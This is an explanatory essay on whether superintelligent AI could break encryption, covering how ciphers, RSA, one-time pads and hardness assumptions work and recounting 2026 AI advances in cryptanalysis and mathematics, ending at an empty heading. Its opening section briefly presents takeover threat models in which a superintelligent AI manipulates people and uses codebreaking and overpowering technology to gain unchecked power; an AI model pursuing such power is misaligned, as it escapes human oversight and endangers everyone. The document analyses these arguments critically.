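# Could superintelligent AI break encryption and transform science, and would that give its holder dangerous power?

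## What is being claimed, and how encryption works

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, hospitals, armies, messaging apps and almost every website depend on it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, which is why some people worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They argue that such an AI would be so much better than people at mathematics and research that it would discover new technology and ways to break codes. This, they say, would give whoever controls the AI, or the AI itself, power that nobody else could check.

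### The argument and where it can fail

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. *The Problem* (2024), from MIRI, a research institute that expects catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, starts from the leading AI companies' stated goal of making AI that can do whatever a person can, including hard theoretical physics. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains why skill at mathematics would matter outside the field, treating cryptography as the most immediate real-world use of mathematics. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that if AI ended encryption between strangers, governments would become much more able to watch people, and intelligence agencies would probably keep the discovery secret. Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*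 recaps a wider version of the argument, in which superintelligent AI also manipulates people and creates overpowering technologies, so codebreaking would be only one of its tools.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. AI could become superb at mathematics but stay mediocre at research that needs a laboratory. It could be superb at both and still break no important code, because a fast way to break it may not exist. Press coverage in October 2026 tended to skip over these distinctions. OpenAI had just published solutions to hundreds of hard mathematical problems, and Roberts (2026), in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, noted that the documents contained no new way to attack anyone's computer. People were alarmed about what the same system might find next. By December, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the AI companies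 had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

A real break might also be less useful to its owner than it seems. Defenders can replace the broken code, and rivals can find the same weakness soon afterward. The strongest form of the argument concludes that the owner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. That would require much more than the ability to read other people's messages.

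### The four basic tools

A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt a message and to decrypt it. Nearly all encryption worked this way from Roman times until the 1970s. The modern standard is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which mixes a block of data with the key, scrambles the result, and repeats this ten or more times. Symmetric ciphers are fast and, as far as anyone knows, very strong. But both parties need the key before they start, and two strangers on the internet have no private way to share it.

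Public-key cryptography avoids that problem. Each person has a pair of keys, a public key that anyone may use and a private key that only its owner holds. In the simplest arrangement, a stranger encrypts a message with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt it. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, the first practical system available to the public, named after their surnames. Public-key methods are slow, so in practice people use them to agree on a symmetric key and then use a symmetric cipher for everything else.

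A digital signature reverses the roles of the two keys. The owner of the private key uses it to make a number that depends on the message, and anyone with the public key can check that number. Phones check signatures before installing updates, and a Bitcoin payment needs one to be valid.

The last tool, the hash function, usually needs no key. It turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, compares this string to a digital fingerprint that changes completely if even the smallest detail of the original changes. Signature schemes normally sign a document's fingerprint because the document itself may be very long.

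### What happens when a browser opens a secure page

All four tools work together each time a browser opens a page whose address starts with "https". The rules are in a public standard, which Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out in detail. In outline:

1. The browser sends the server a random number, a list of the symmetric ciphers and hash functions it can use, and a "key share", which is the public half of a key pair.
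2. The server picks from the list and returns a key share of its own. Each side combines its own private half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who saw both public halves cannot work it out, unless they can solve the underlying mathematical problem. Everything after this point travels in encrypted form.
3. The server sends a certificate, in which an organisation that browsers trust vouches, with its own digital signature, that a certain public key belongs to this website. The server then signs the whole conversation so far with the matching private key. Without this step the browser might have agreed on a perfectly good secret with an impostor.
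4. Each side sends a check value, which it computes from the whole conversation and the shared secret, so that any tampering shows up.
5. The two sides then cut the page and everything else they send into records, and protect each record with a symmetric cipher.

A headline about "broken encryption" could refer to any of these parts, with very different consequences. Someone who can defeat the key agreement in the second step can read the traffic, including traffic they recorded years ago. Someone who can forge signatures can pose as a bank from then on, but still can't read old recordings. Breaking the symmetric cipher would expose the records directly, even if the key agreement was secure.

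### RSA with small numbers

RSA uses remainder arithmetic, in which you divide the result of each calculation by a fixed number and keep only the remainder. Suppose Alice wants to receive secret messages. She picks two prime numbers, 11 and 17, and multiplies them to get 187. She also works out (11 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 160 and picks a number that shares no factor with 160 other than 1, say 7. Her public key is the pair 187 and 7, which she can publish.

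To find her private key, she looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when it is multiplied by 7 and the result is divided by 160. She gets 23, since 7 × 23 = 161.

Bob wants to send her the number 3. He raises it to the power 7, which gives 2,187, divides by 187, and keeps the remainder, 130. That is the encrypted message. To read it, Alice raises 130 to the power 23 and again keeps the remainder on division by 187. She can get there by repeated squaring:

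- 130² leaves 70
- 130⁴ leaves 38
- 130⁸ leaves 135
- 130¹⁶ leaves 86

Because 23 = 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, she multiplies 86 × 38 × 70 × 130 = 29,738,800. Dividing this by 187 leaves a remainder of 3, which is Bob's number.

This works because, by Leonhard Euler's theorem, any number that shares no factor with 187 leaves a remainder of 1 when it is raised to the power 160 and divided by 187. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 7 × 23 = 161. The first 160 powers leave a remainder of 1, so the one remaining power gives back the message. Alice can also sign a message by using her keys in the opposite order. To sign 3, she raises it to the power 23 and gets 181. Anyone can raise 181 to the power 7 and get 3 back, but only the holder of 23 could have produced 181.

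The eavesdropper, Eve, has seen 187, 7 and 130. She tries dividing 187 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and finds that it is 11 × 17. She then repeats Alice's steps, calculating 10 × 16 = 160 and finding that the partner of 7 is 23. Now she can read this message and every later one, and sign as Alice too. Any other way of finding 160 would also give her the factors of 187, because 187 − 160 + 1 = 28 is the sum of the two primes, and the only two numbers that add up to 28 and multiply to 187 are 11 and 17.

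(Real systems also mix random padding into each message before encrypting it. Otherwise Eve could encrypt every likely message with the public key and see which one matched.)

Size protects real keys. In 2020 a French and American team factored the 250-digit challenge number RSA-250, which took 2,700 years of computing time on powerful cores, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to Phys.org's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* reports that a slightly larger number, RSA-896, has also been factored, and credits AI with helping to factor both numbers. RSA-2048, the size in wide use, has 617 digits.

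### Other hard problems, and quantum computers

Public-key codes also rely on problems other than factoring. In the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, the codemaker takes a point on a certain kind of curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result, and the attacker has to find that number. In learning with errors, the attacker has a long list of linear equations in the same unknowns, each slightly wrong, and has to find the unknowns. School algebra would be enough if the equations were exact, but with small errors and hundreds of unknowns, no published method is fast. Learning with errors is a lattice problem, meaning that it amounts to searching among the points of a regular grid in many dimensions.

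A quantum computer stores information in physical states that can combine 0 and 1, and for a few kinds of problem it can make the wrong answers cancel out. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms quickly, which would break both RSA and elliptic curves. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace them with codes that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. No quantum computer large enough to run Shor's attack on these codes exists yet. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, points out that everyone is still using RSA 32 years after Shor's discovery, and doubts that the threat deserves much fear. The usual reply, which AI Frontiers repeats, is that an adversary can store encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

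### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure the strength of a code in bits. If the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, the code has n bits of security, and every extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The table shows how quickly the attack time grows, first for one machine that carries out a billion steps a second, then for a billion of those machines working together.

| Steps | In ordinary figures | One machine | A billion machines |
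|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 2⁶⁴ | 18 billion billion | 585 years | 18 seconds |
| 2¹²⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years | 11 trillion years |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁶⁰ years | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

A rich attacker can hope to carry out 2⁶⁴ steps, but nobody can carry out 2¹²⁸, however much they spend on computers. To break a 128-bit code, an attacker has to find a better method, one that lowers the exponent. Someone with mathematical talent might find such a method, which money alone can't provide.

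A key's length can differ from its bits of security. A 128-bit AES key gives about 128 bits of security, because no known attack does much better than trying every key. RSA needs far longer keys, because factoring methods are much better than trying every divisor. *Security Level*, part of the documentation for the Crypto++ cryptography library, equates 128 bits of security with a 3,072-bit RSA number or an elliptic-curve key of about 256 bits. It rates RSA-2048 at 112 bits. *New RSA number factored*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, rates RSA-260 at about 74 bits. The difference between 74 and 112 bits means about 275 billion times as much work.

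In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that lowered the exponent for HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. For the smallest test version, the number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, and an impractical attack became a few hours' work for one server. At a billion steps a second, 2³⁸ steps should take less than five minutes, but the attack takes longer because each "step" is an operation that may take a computer many instructions. The times in the table are therefore a rough guide at best.

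All these figures describe the best published attack, and they can only go down. The *Recommendation for Key Management* from NIST, the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, says to expect any algorithm and key size to become more vulnerable over time.

### A result on paper and a break in practice

Theorists mostly prove asymptotic results, which describe how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. An attacker cares about the number of steps at the key sizes people really use, and asymptotic results can be a completely unreliable guide to that number.

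Suppose a code has keys of n bits, and the known attack on it takes 2ⁿ steps. Someone then discovers a new attack that takes 2²⁰⁰ × n³ steps. In theory this is a major advance, because the number of steps grows as the cube of n rather than exponentially. At n = 1,000, the new attack takes about 2²³⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but nobody can carry out 2²³⁰ steps either. At n = 128, the new attack is far slower than the old one, taking 2²²¹ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The constant 2²⁰⁰ makes the new attack impractical at any key length, so the code is as safe in practice as it was before.

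Something close to this happened at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic announced that AI had found a quantum algorithm for the structured lattice problems behind the main post-quantum standards. (A structured lattice has extra regularity, which makes keys smaller but may also help an attacker.) The algorithm is quasipolynomial, meaning its running time grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls asking people in 2022 why they did not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never getting an answer that fully satisfied him. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) calls the result a huge development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat codes, but no imminent danger to current encryption. The algorithm needs a quantum computer, and its constants appear to make it impractical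 even on a large one. Privacy International repeats a description of the required computing power as "galactic".

Such results may still be dangerous, though. As Aaronson also says, constants can be improved and very often are. Cryptographers learn from an asymptotic advance that a problem has a weakness they had not known about, and other people or AI models can then work on it. It is very hard to predict from the theorem how long that will take, or whether the advance will ever help at the problem sizes used in practice.

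The two kinds of result also have to be checked differently. When an attack runs in a few hours, as the one on the small version of HAWK does, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, explains that the speed-up Anthropic found against a weakened form of AES is much harder to confirm. A computer-checkable proof helps there, but human experts still have to make sure it proves the theorem that matters for the cipher.

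## What no intelligence could break, and what rests on unproved assumptions

Some limits on codebreaking hold against any attacker, however intelligent. One kind of code reveals nothing about a message's content without the key, and physics limits how many keys anyone can try. These limits only partly protect the codes in everyday use. Those codes are also safe only if there is no shortcut that avoids trying every key, and nobody has proved that for any of them.

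### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a symmetric cipher whose key is a string of random letters as long as the message. Alice and Bob each hold a copy of the key. To send ATTACK, Alice numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the message to the matching letter of the key, and subtracts 26 whenever a total goes past 25. With the key WJPZLE she gets WCIZNO. Bob subtracts the key to read the message, and both of them destroy the part of the key they used.

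Suppose Eve intercepts WCIZNO and can try all 308,915,776 six-letter keys in an instant. Her results will include these:

| Key tried | Message |
|---|---|
| WJPZLE | ATTACK |
| TYDVAL | DEFEND |
| FYPRWK | RETIRE |

Every other six-letter string turns up too, exactly once. She ends up with a list that she could have written before she intercepted anything.

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, published the general proof in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). For any message and any ciphertext of the same length, exactly one key turns the first into the second. All keys are equally likely, so Eve had the same chance of seeing WCIZNO whichever message Alice sent. By the rules of probability, if she thought an attack was 70% likely before seeing it, she should still think so afterward. She learns only the length of the message. The proof assumes nothing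 about her computer or her intelligence, so it also applies to a superintelligence.

No shorter key can give the same guarantee. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, some messages will be missing from Eve's list, and she can rule them out. The key also has to be truly random, and Alice must never use it twice. If she reuses it, Eve can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. That is often enough to recover both. American codebreakers read Soviet messages this way in the Venona project, after the Soviets had reused pages of their pads.

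Two governments can send a disk of random numbers by courier and use the numbers up over several months, but an online shop can't do that for every customer. Schneier (2018) objects in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* that pads replace the easy problem of designing an algorithm with the much harder problems of managing keys and physically guarding them. A pad doesn't prevent tampering either. If Eve correctly guesses that the message is ATTACK, she can work out the key and send DEFEND instead. Alice and Bob can add an equally unbreakable check against this, but it uses up more of their shared key.

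### Trying every key

Everyday ciphers protect huge amounts of data with one short key, so Shannon's guarantee doesn't cover them. When AES-256 encrypts a hundred or so letters of English, normally only one key will decrypt them into readable text, and an attacker who tried every key would find that key.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ordinary computer that counts through all the 256-bit keys has to overwrite at least one bit for each, so the counting alone takes

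2²⁵⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. The attacker would need its entire output for nearly 3 × 10²² years, about two trillion times the age of the universe, before testing a single key. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space, would reduce the energy needed by only a factor of 100.

For 128-bit keys, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁸ joules, which thirty large power stations could supply in a year, so Landauer's limit doesn't rule out a search through 2¹²⁸ keys. But real computers use far more energy than the limit requires. In 2012 they used about a billion times the minimum for each operation, and at that rate counting through the keys would use more than a million years of the world's energy production. Superintelligent AI might design computers that close some of this gap, which is one reason to prefer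 256-bit keys for secrets that must be kept for a long time.

Landauer's argument applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which never erases any, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has built one on anything like the necessary scale. The physicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann estimated the maximum speed at which matter could compute. By his figure, a computer with the mass of the Earth could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take about 10⁷² years. If an attacker can only search, the defender can always make the search impractical by using a longer key.

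Quantum computers would make searching faster. An ordinary computer looking for one key among N has to try about half of them on average. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, starts with all N candidates in combination and repeats an operation that each time makes the right one slightly more likely to appear. After about √N repetitions, it is almost certain to appear. Schneier explains that this effectively halves the key length, since the square root of 2²⁵⁶ is 2¹²⁸. AES-256 would keep 128 bits of security, which is plenty.

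AES-128 would fall to 64 bits of security, but the attack would be harder than it looks from that figure. Its repeated steps must run one after another, so a million quantum computers sharing the work would finish only a thousand times sooner than one.

Theorists have also proved that no quantum computer can do substantially better than Grover's algorithm if all it can do is test keys. A superintelligence would face the same limit unless it found a pattern in the cipher that made most of the testing unnecessary.

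### P versus NP

Nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher has no such pattern. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) gives the example of packing suitcases. Finding an arrangement that fits everything in may take many attempts, but it is easy to see whether a given arrangement works. Codebreaking is in NP too, because a computer can quickly check a proposed decryption by encrypting it again and comparing the result with the original ciphertext.

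If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving such problems would break every code except the one-time pad and its relatives, but it might have more important uses than codebreaking. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, points out that computers could then find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof down. They could also learn from examples any task that has a simple procedure behind it.

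Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. But even a proof of this would not make codes safe. It would show that some problems have hard cases, which might be very rare, whereas a code has to be hard to break for nearly every key that people pick at random. It might also have no bearing on the problems that codes use. Researchers don't think factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast way to factor could exist even if P and NP differ. And the proof would be an asymptotic result, with no guarantee for keys of 128 or 256 bits. (The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026, was a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and the refutation left the P versus NP question open.)

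### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, any of which could be ours. They differ in how hard NP problems are and in whether that hardness can be used to keep secrets. A one-way function, which appears in the table, is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse for almost any input.

| World | What is true there | What codes could exist |
|---|---|---|
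| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | One-time pads and their relatives |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | The same, in practice |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but nobody can make one together with its answer | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures as well |
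| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | All of these, and public-key encryption |

Impagliazzo illustrates Pessiland with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss in front of the class. In Pessiland, Grouse can set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Such problems are useless for codes, because the intended reader of a message needs the answer to decode it.

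Yuval Ishai, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that most cryptographers think we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. The same article describes a discovery by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that ties the existence of one-way functions to a single problem, finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a set time. A tiny program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin tosses usually takes a program about as long as the list of results. One-way functions exist if and only if this problem is hard on average. If they don't exist, symmetric and public-key codes both fail.

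Impagliazzo simplified his worlds by assuming that if a fast algorithm exists, everyone knows it. In reality, we may live in Algorithmica or Minicrypt without having noticed. AI can't change which world we live in, since that is a mathematical fact, but it could find an algorithm that shows we were wrong about it. Doge Protocol (2023), a pseudonymous user of a mailing list on post-quantum codes, asked in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* whether AI might learn to break such codes. Bas Westerbaan of the internet company Cloudflare replied that cryptographers design codes in the hope that breaking them takes at least a certain amount of effort, and have sometimes been wrong. But he added that some problems may have no solution much faster than the known ones, in which case even a future AI would make no difference.

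### What would survive in Minicrypt

In Minicrypt, Alice and Bob could still use AES if they had shared a key beforehand. They could also sign messages, even though a signature scheme has a public and a private key. Leslie Lamport invented a way to do this in the 1970s. Suppose Alice will have to answer yes or no to some question. She picks two large random numbers, one for each answer, applies a one-way function to both, and publishes the results. To answer yes, she reveals the first number. Anyone can apply the function to it and check that the result matches the one she published, but a forger would have to reverse the function. To sign a long document, Alice uses 256 such pairs, one for each bit of the document's fingerprint, and never uses them again. Later schemes let one public key cover many signatures.

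Software updates and cryptocurrencies could therefore continue, as AI Frontiers notes, but many would need new signature schemes. RSA signatures would no longer be secure, because any working RSA key can also be used to encrypt.

Two strangers could no longer agree on a secret while others listen. A browser could still check a website's signature, but it could not set up a private connection with the site unless they already shared a secret. Impagliazzo adds that secure elections over a public channel would also be impossible.

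People have built large systems using only symmetric cryptography. Schneier's examples are Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, and the GSM mobile phone standard. GSM can work this way because each phone's SIM card holds a secret key that the network also knows. But whoever runs the central service can read everything, and AI Frontiers expects that governments would ask for access. Schneier suggests making each key from five pieces, one from each of five servers. If the pieces are random numbers that the users add together, four dishonest servers learn nothing about the total, for the same reason that Eve learns nothing from a one-time pad. The fifth server has to stay honest, and every user still has to share a secret with each server from the start.

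Proving that we live in Minicrypt would be very hard, because the proof would have to show that one-way functions exist and also how to break every possible scheme for agreeing on a secret in public. Impagliazzo could not see how anyone would begin the second task. In practice, public-key schemes might fail one after another, and if they failed faster than anyone could replace them, the result would be much the same.

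### Mathematics and muddle

There is good reason to expect public-key codes to fail first. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, quotes the British mathematician Ian Cassels, who called cryptography "a mixture of mathematics and muddle" and warned that without the muddle, an enemy can use the mathematics against you. Public-key codes contain a lot of mathematics because they need an operation that anyone can do but only one person can undo, with rules exact enough for the undoing to work every time.

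The small RSA example shows how Eve can exploit these rules. With Alice's public key of 187 and 7, the number 3 encrypts to 130 and the number 2 encrypts to 128. Multiplying 130 by 128 and dividing by 187 leaves a remainder of 184, which is what 6 encrypts to. Eve can therefore make an encrypted 6 without knowing either original message. Random padding blocks this trick, but RSA depends on the regularity that makes it possible. Alice can decrypt messages because the powers of a number, once reduced to remainders, repeat in a cycle. Shor's quantum algorithm breaks RSA by finding the length of such a cycle.

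AES has no comparable rule. Changing one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the result, in a way that looks random. Green, writing in July 2026, doubts that large amounts of extra intelligence will help much in breaking symmetric ciphers such as AES, though he allows that AI might eventually make progress with entirely new techniques. He worries more about public-key codes, because people have found only a handful of structures suitable for building them.

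Symmetric ciphers are also easier to repair. Designers can add rounds or lengthen the key, and each extra bit of key doubles the work of a search. Schneier cannot imagine anyone breaking a hypothetical version of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds unless mathematics is fundamentally different from what we think. Doubling the length of an RSA key, by contrast, makes Shor's attack only eight times harder.

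The distinction isn't perfectly clean. AES's scrambling is built around a neat algebraic formula, and in the early 2000s some cryptographers hoped to write the whole cipher as equations and solve them for the key. Nobody has made this work. Scrambling also gives less protection if it is badly designed. In 2004, Chinese researchers broke MD5, a very widely used hash function, by finding pairs of messages with the same hash. According to PlanetMath, an online mathematics encyclopedia, many symmetric and public-key designs have turned out to be insecure within weeks.

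### What decades of failed attacks are worth

Nearly all the evidence that real codes are safe comes from failed attempts to break them. How strongly this suggests that a superintelligence would also fail depends partly on how hard people have tried. AI Frontiers notes that the main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, and perhaps a few hundred for any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. Green thinks too few people have studied even RSA for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

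A small field can miss an attack, as happened with SIKE, a post-quantum encryption scheme. In 2022, after SIKE had passed NIST's early rounds of testing, researchers found an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary PC. They used a 1997 theorem that SIKE's designers had not connected with their problem. An AI that knew all of mathematics would be well placed to find more connections like this, even without exceptional intelligence.

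The record on older problems is more reassuring. Factoring has become easier. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit number as a challenge and expected it to last for an immense time, but others factored it in 1994. But since then, the best general method for ordinary computers has stayed essentially the same, and the size of the largest number factored has grown slowly enough to remain well below the size of keys in use. PlanetMath describes the best known attacks on elliptic curves as not much better than brute force, apart from a few weak families of curve. The best published single-key attack on full AES-128 dates from 2011 and is about four times faster than brute force. Somebody would probably have found a simple flaw in any of these codes by now, but a flaw that takes a deep new idea to see could still be there.

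Designers of lattice codes have another argument, based on learning with errors, the problem behind many of these codes. Theorists have proved that anyone who can solve random examples of it can also solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. In a 2025 Doge Protocol discussion, the cryptographer Daniel Apon contrasted it with finding the shortest route around London's pubs, a kind of problem that is very hard in the worst case but usually easy in practice, because nobody arranged the pubs to be difficult. He concluded that learning algorithms would make little progress on learning with errors.

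His argument works best against a neural network that tries to guess the answers directly. It is much weaker against AI that invents new algorithms, as a mathematician would. The theorem he relies on also does not prove that the hardest cases are really hard. Cook sees no reason why lattices should be immune to new mathematical discoveries.

Cook argues that proving something mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, does not break any code, because an attack needs a new idea. That is true of the theorem itself, but its proof may contain new ideas that are useful elsewhere.

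A scheme's age doesn't guarantee its security either. McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, had survived for nearly fifty years when researchers published a new attack on it in August 2026, acknowledging help from AI. AI Frontiers reports that, by the researchers' preliminary estimates, the attack reduces the work needed to find a key to below the security level NIST requires.

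## How AI came to solve hard problems in mathematics

Some of the problems that AI solved in 2026 had gone unsolved for much longer than RSA has existed. In July 2025, the best models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point. Olympiad problems have known answers, though, so doing well on them did not mean that AI could handle open questions. Sixteen months later, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

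### Proofs that a computer can check

An ordinary proof is an argument for experts, who fill in the small steps themselves. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules, so the reader doesn't have to fill anything in. For example, to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, the author has to define "even" (a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k), write the two numbers as 2k and 2m, and show that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If the author writes 2km instead of 2(k + m), the kernel rejects the proof, and it would catch the same mistake in a proof millions of lines long.

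Writing such proofs by hand is very slow. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which he expected to take years. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI, finished the job in 11 days. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Checking a proof is quick by comparison, so an AI can make thousands of wrong attempts without a person having to read them. Quick checking also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model try many problems and strengthens whatever led to the right answers, which requires an automatic way to tell which answers are right. AI Frontiers credits this kind of clear signal for AI's success in both mathematics and programming. Few other subjects have a signal that is as easy to get or as certain.

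The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is the one that people wanted. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A careless translation of a famous problem might turn it into a much easier one, and the kernel would accept a proof of that. Human experts still have to read the statement, though not the proof.

### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

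In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each interior point has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each interior point has twelve. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps one way and four the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than such grids, so that for large n the number of pairs stays below n^1.01, n^1.0001, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1.

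On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* reports that the model discovered a new family of arrangements that outperforms the grid. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder.

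The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a formula stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the formula never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. The conjecture was that such a formula never sends two points that are far apart to the same place either.

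In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came out of work by the company's model Claude Fable. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The formula turns x, y and z into three new numbers. With u short for 1 + xy and w for 4 + 3xy, they are:

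- u³z + y²uw
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²w
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false. Checking where the points go requires only arithmetic with fractions. For example, the second point goes to a point whose third coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that other people had verified the result by the time he woke up in London the next morning. Ramos and colleagues checked it again in Isabelle, a different proof language. Finding the formula was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao counts 1,299 unwanted terms in the determinant that all have to cancel, and he thinks brute force was unlikely to find such a formula. The two-variable version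 of the conjecture is still open.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that they do. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

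OpenAI used a large team of AI agents, meaning copies of a model that can use tools and work for long periods without help. By the company's account, the work went like this:

1. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. They asked some to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.
2. The agents read from a stored copy of the internet, ran code, and exchanged ideas and results within their groups.
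3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to start from.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each, and passed these on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours turning it into Lean.

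The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on Navier–Stokes alone, roughly as much text as a million novels. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The agents supplied the proof, but people had pointed them toward the most promising problem and shared the best ideas between groups. The approach also drew heavily on the work of two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build solutions with infinite speeds by stacking infinitely many smooth layers. The remaining gap was that, although each layer needed only a smooth force, the combined force was too rough to meet the prize's conditions. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

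The credit is also in dispute. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours about a project by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The pair had been using models from several companies, including OpenAI, on closely related problems. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen the work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

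### One agent and one prompt

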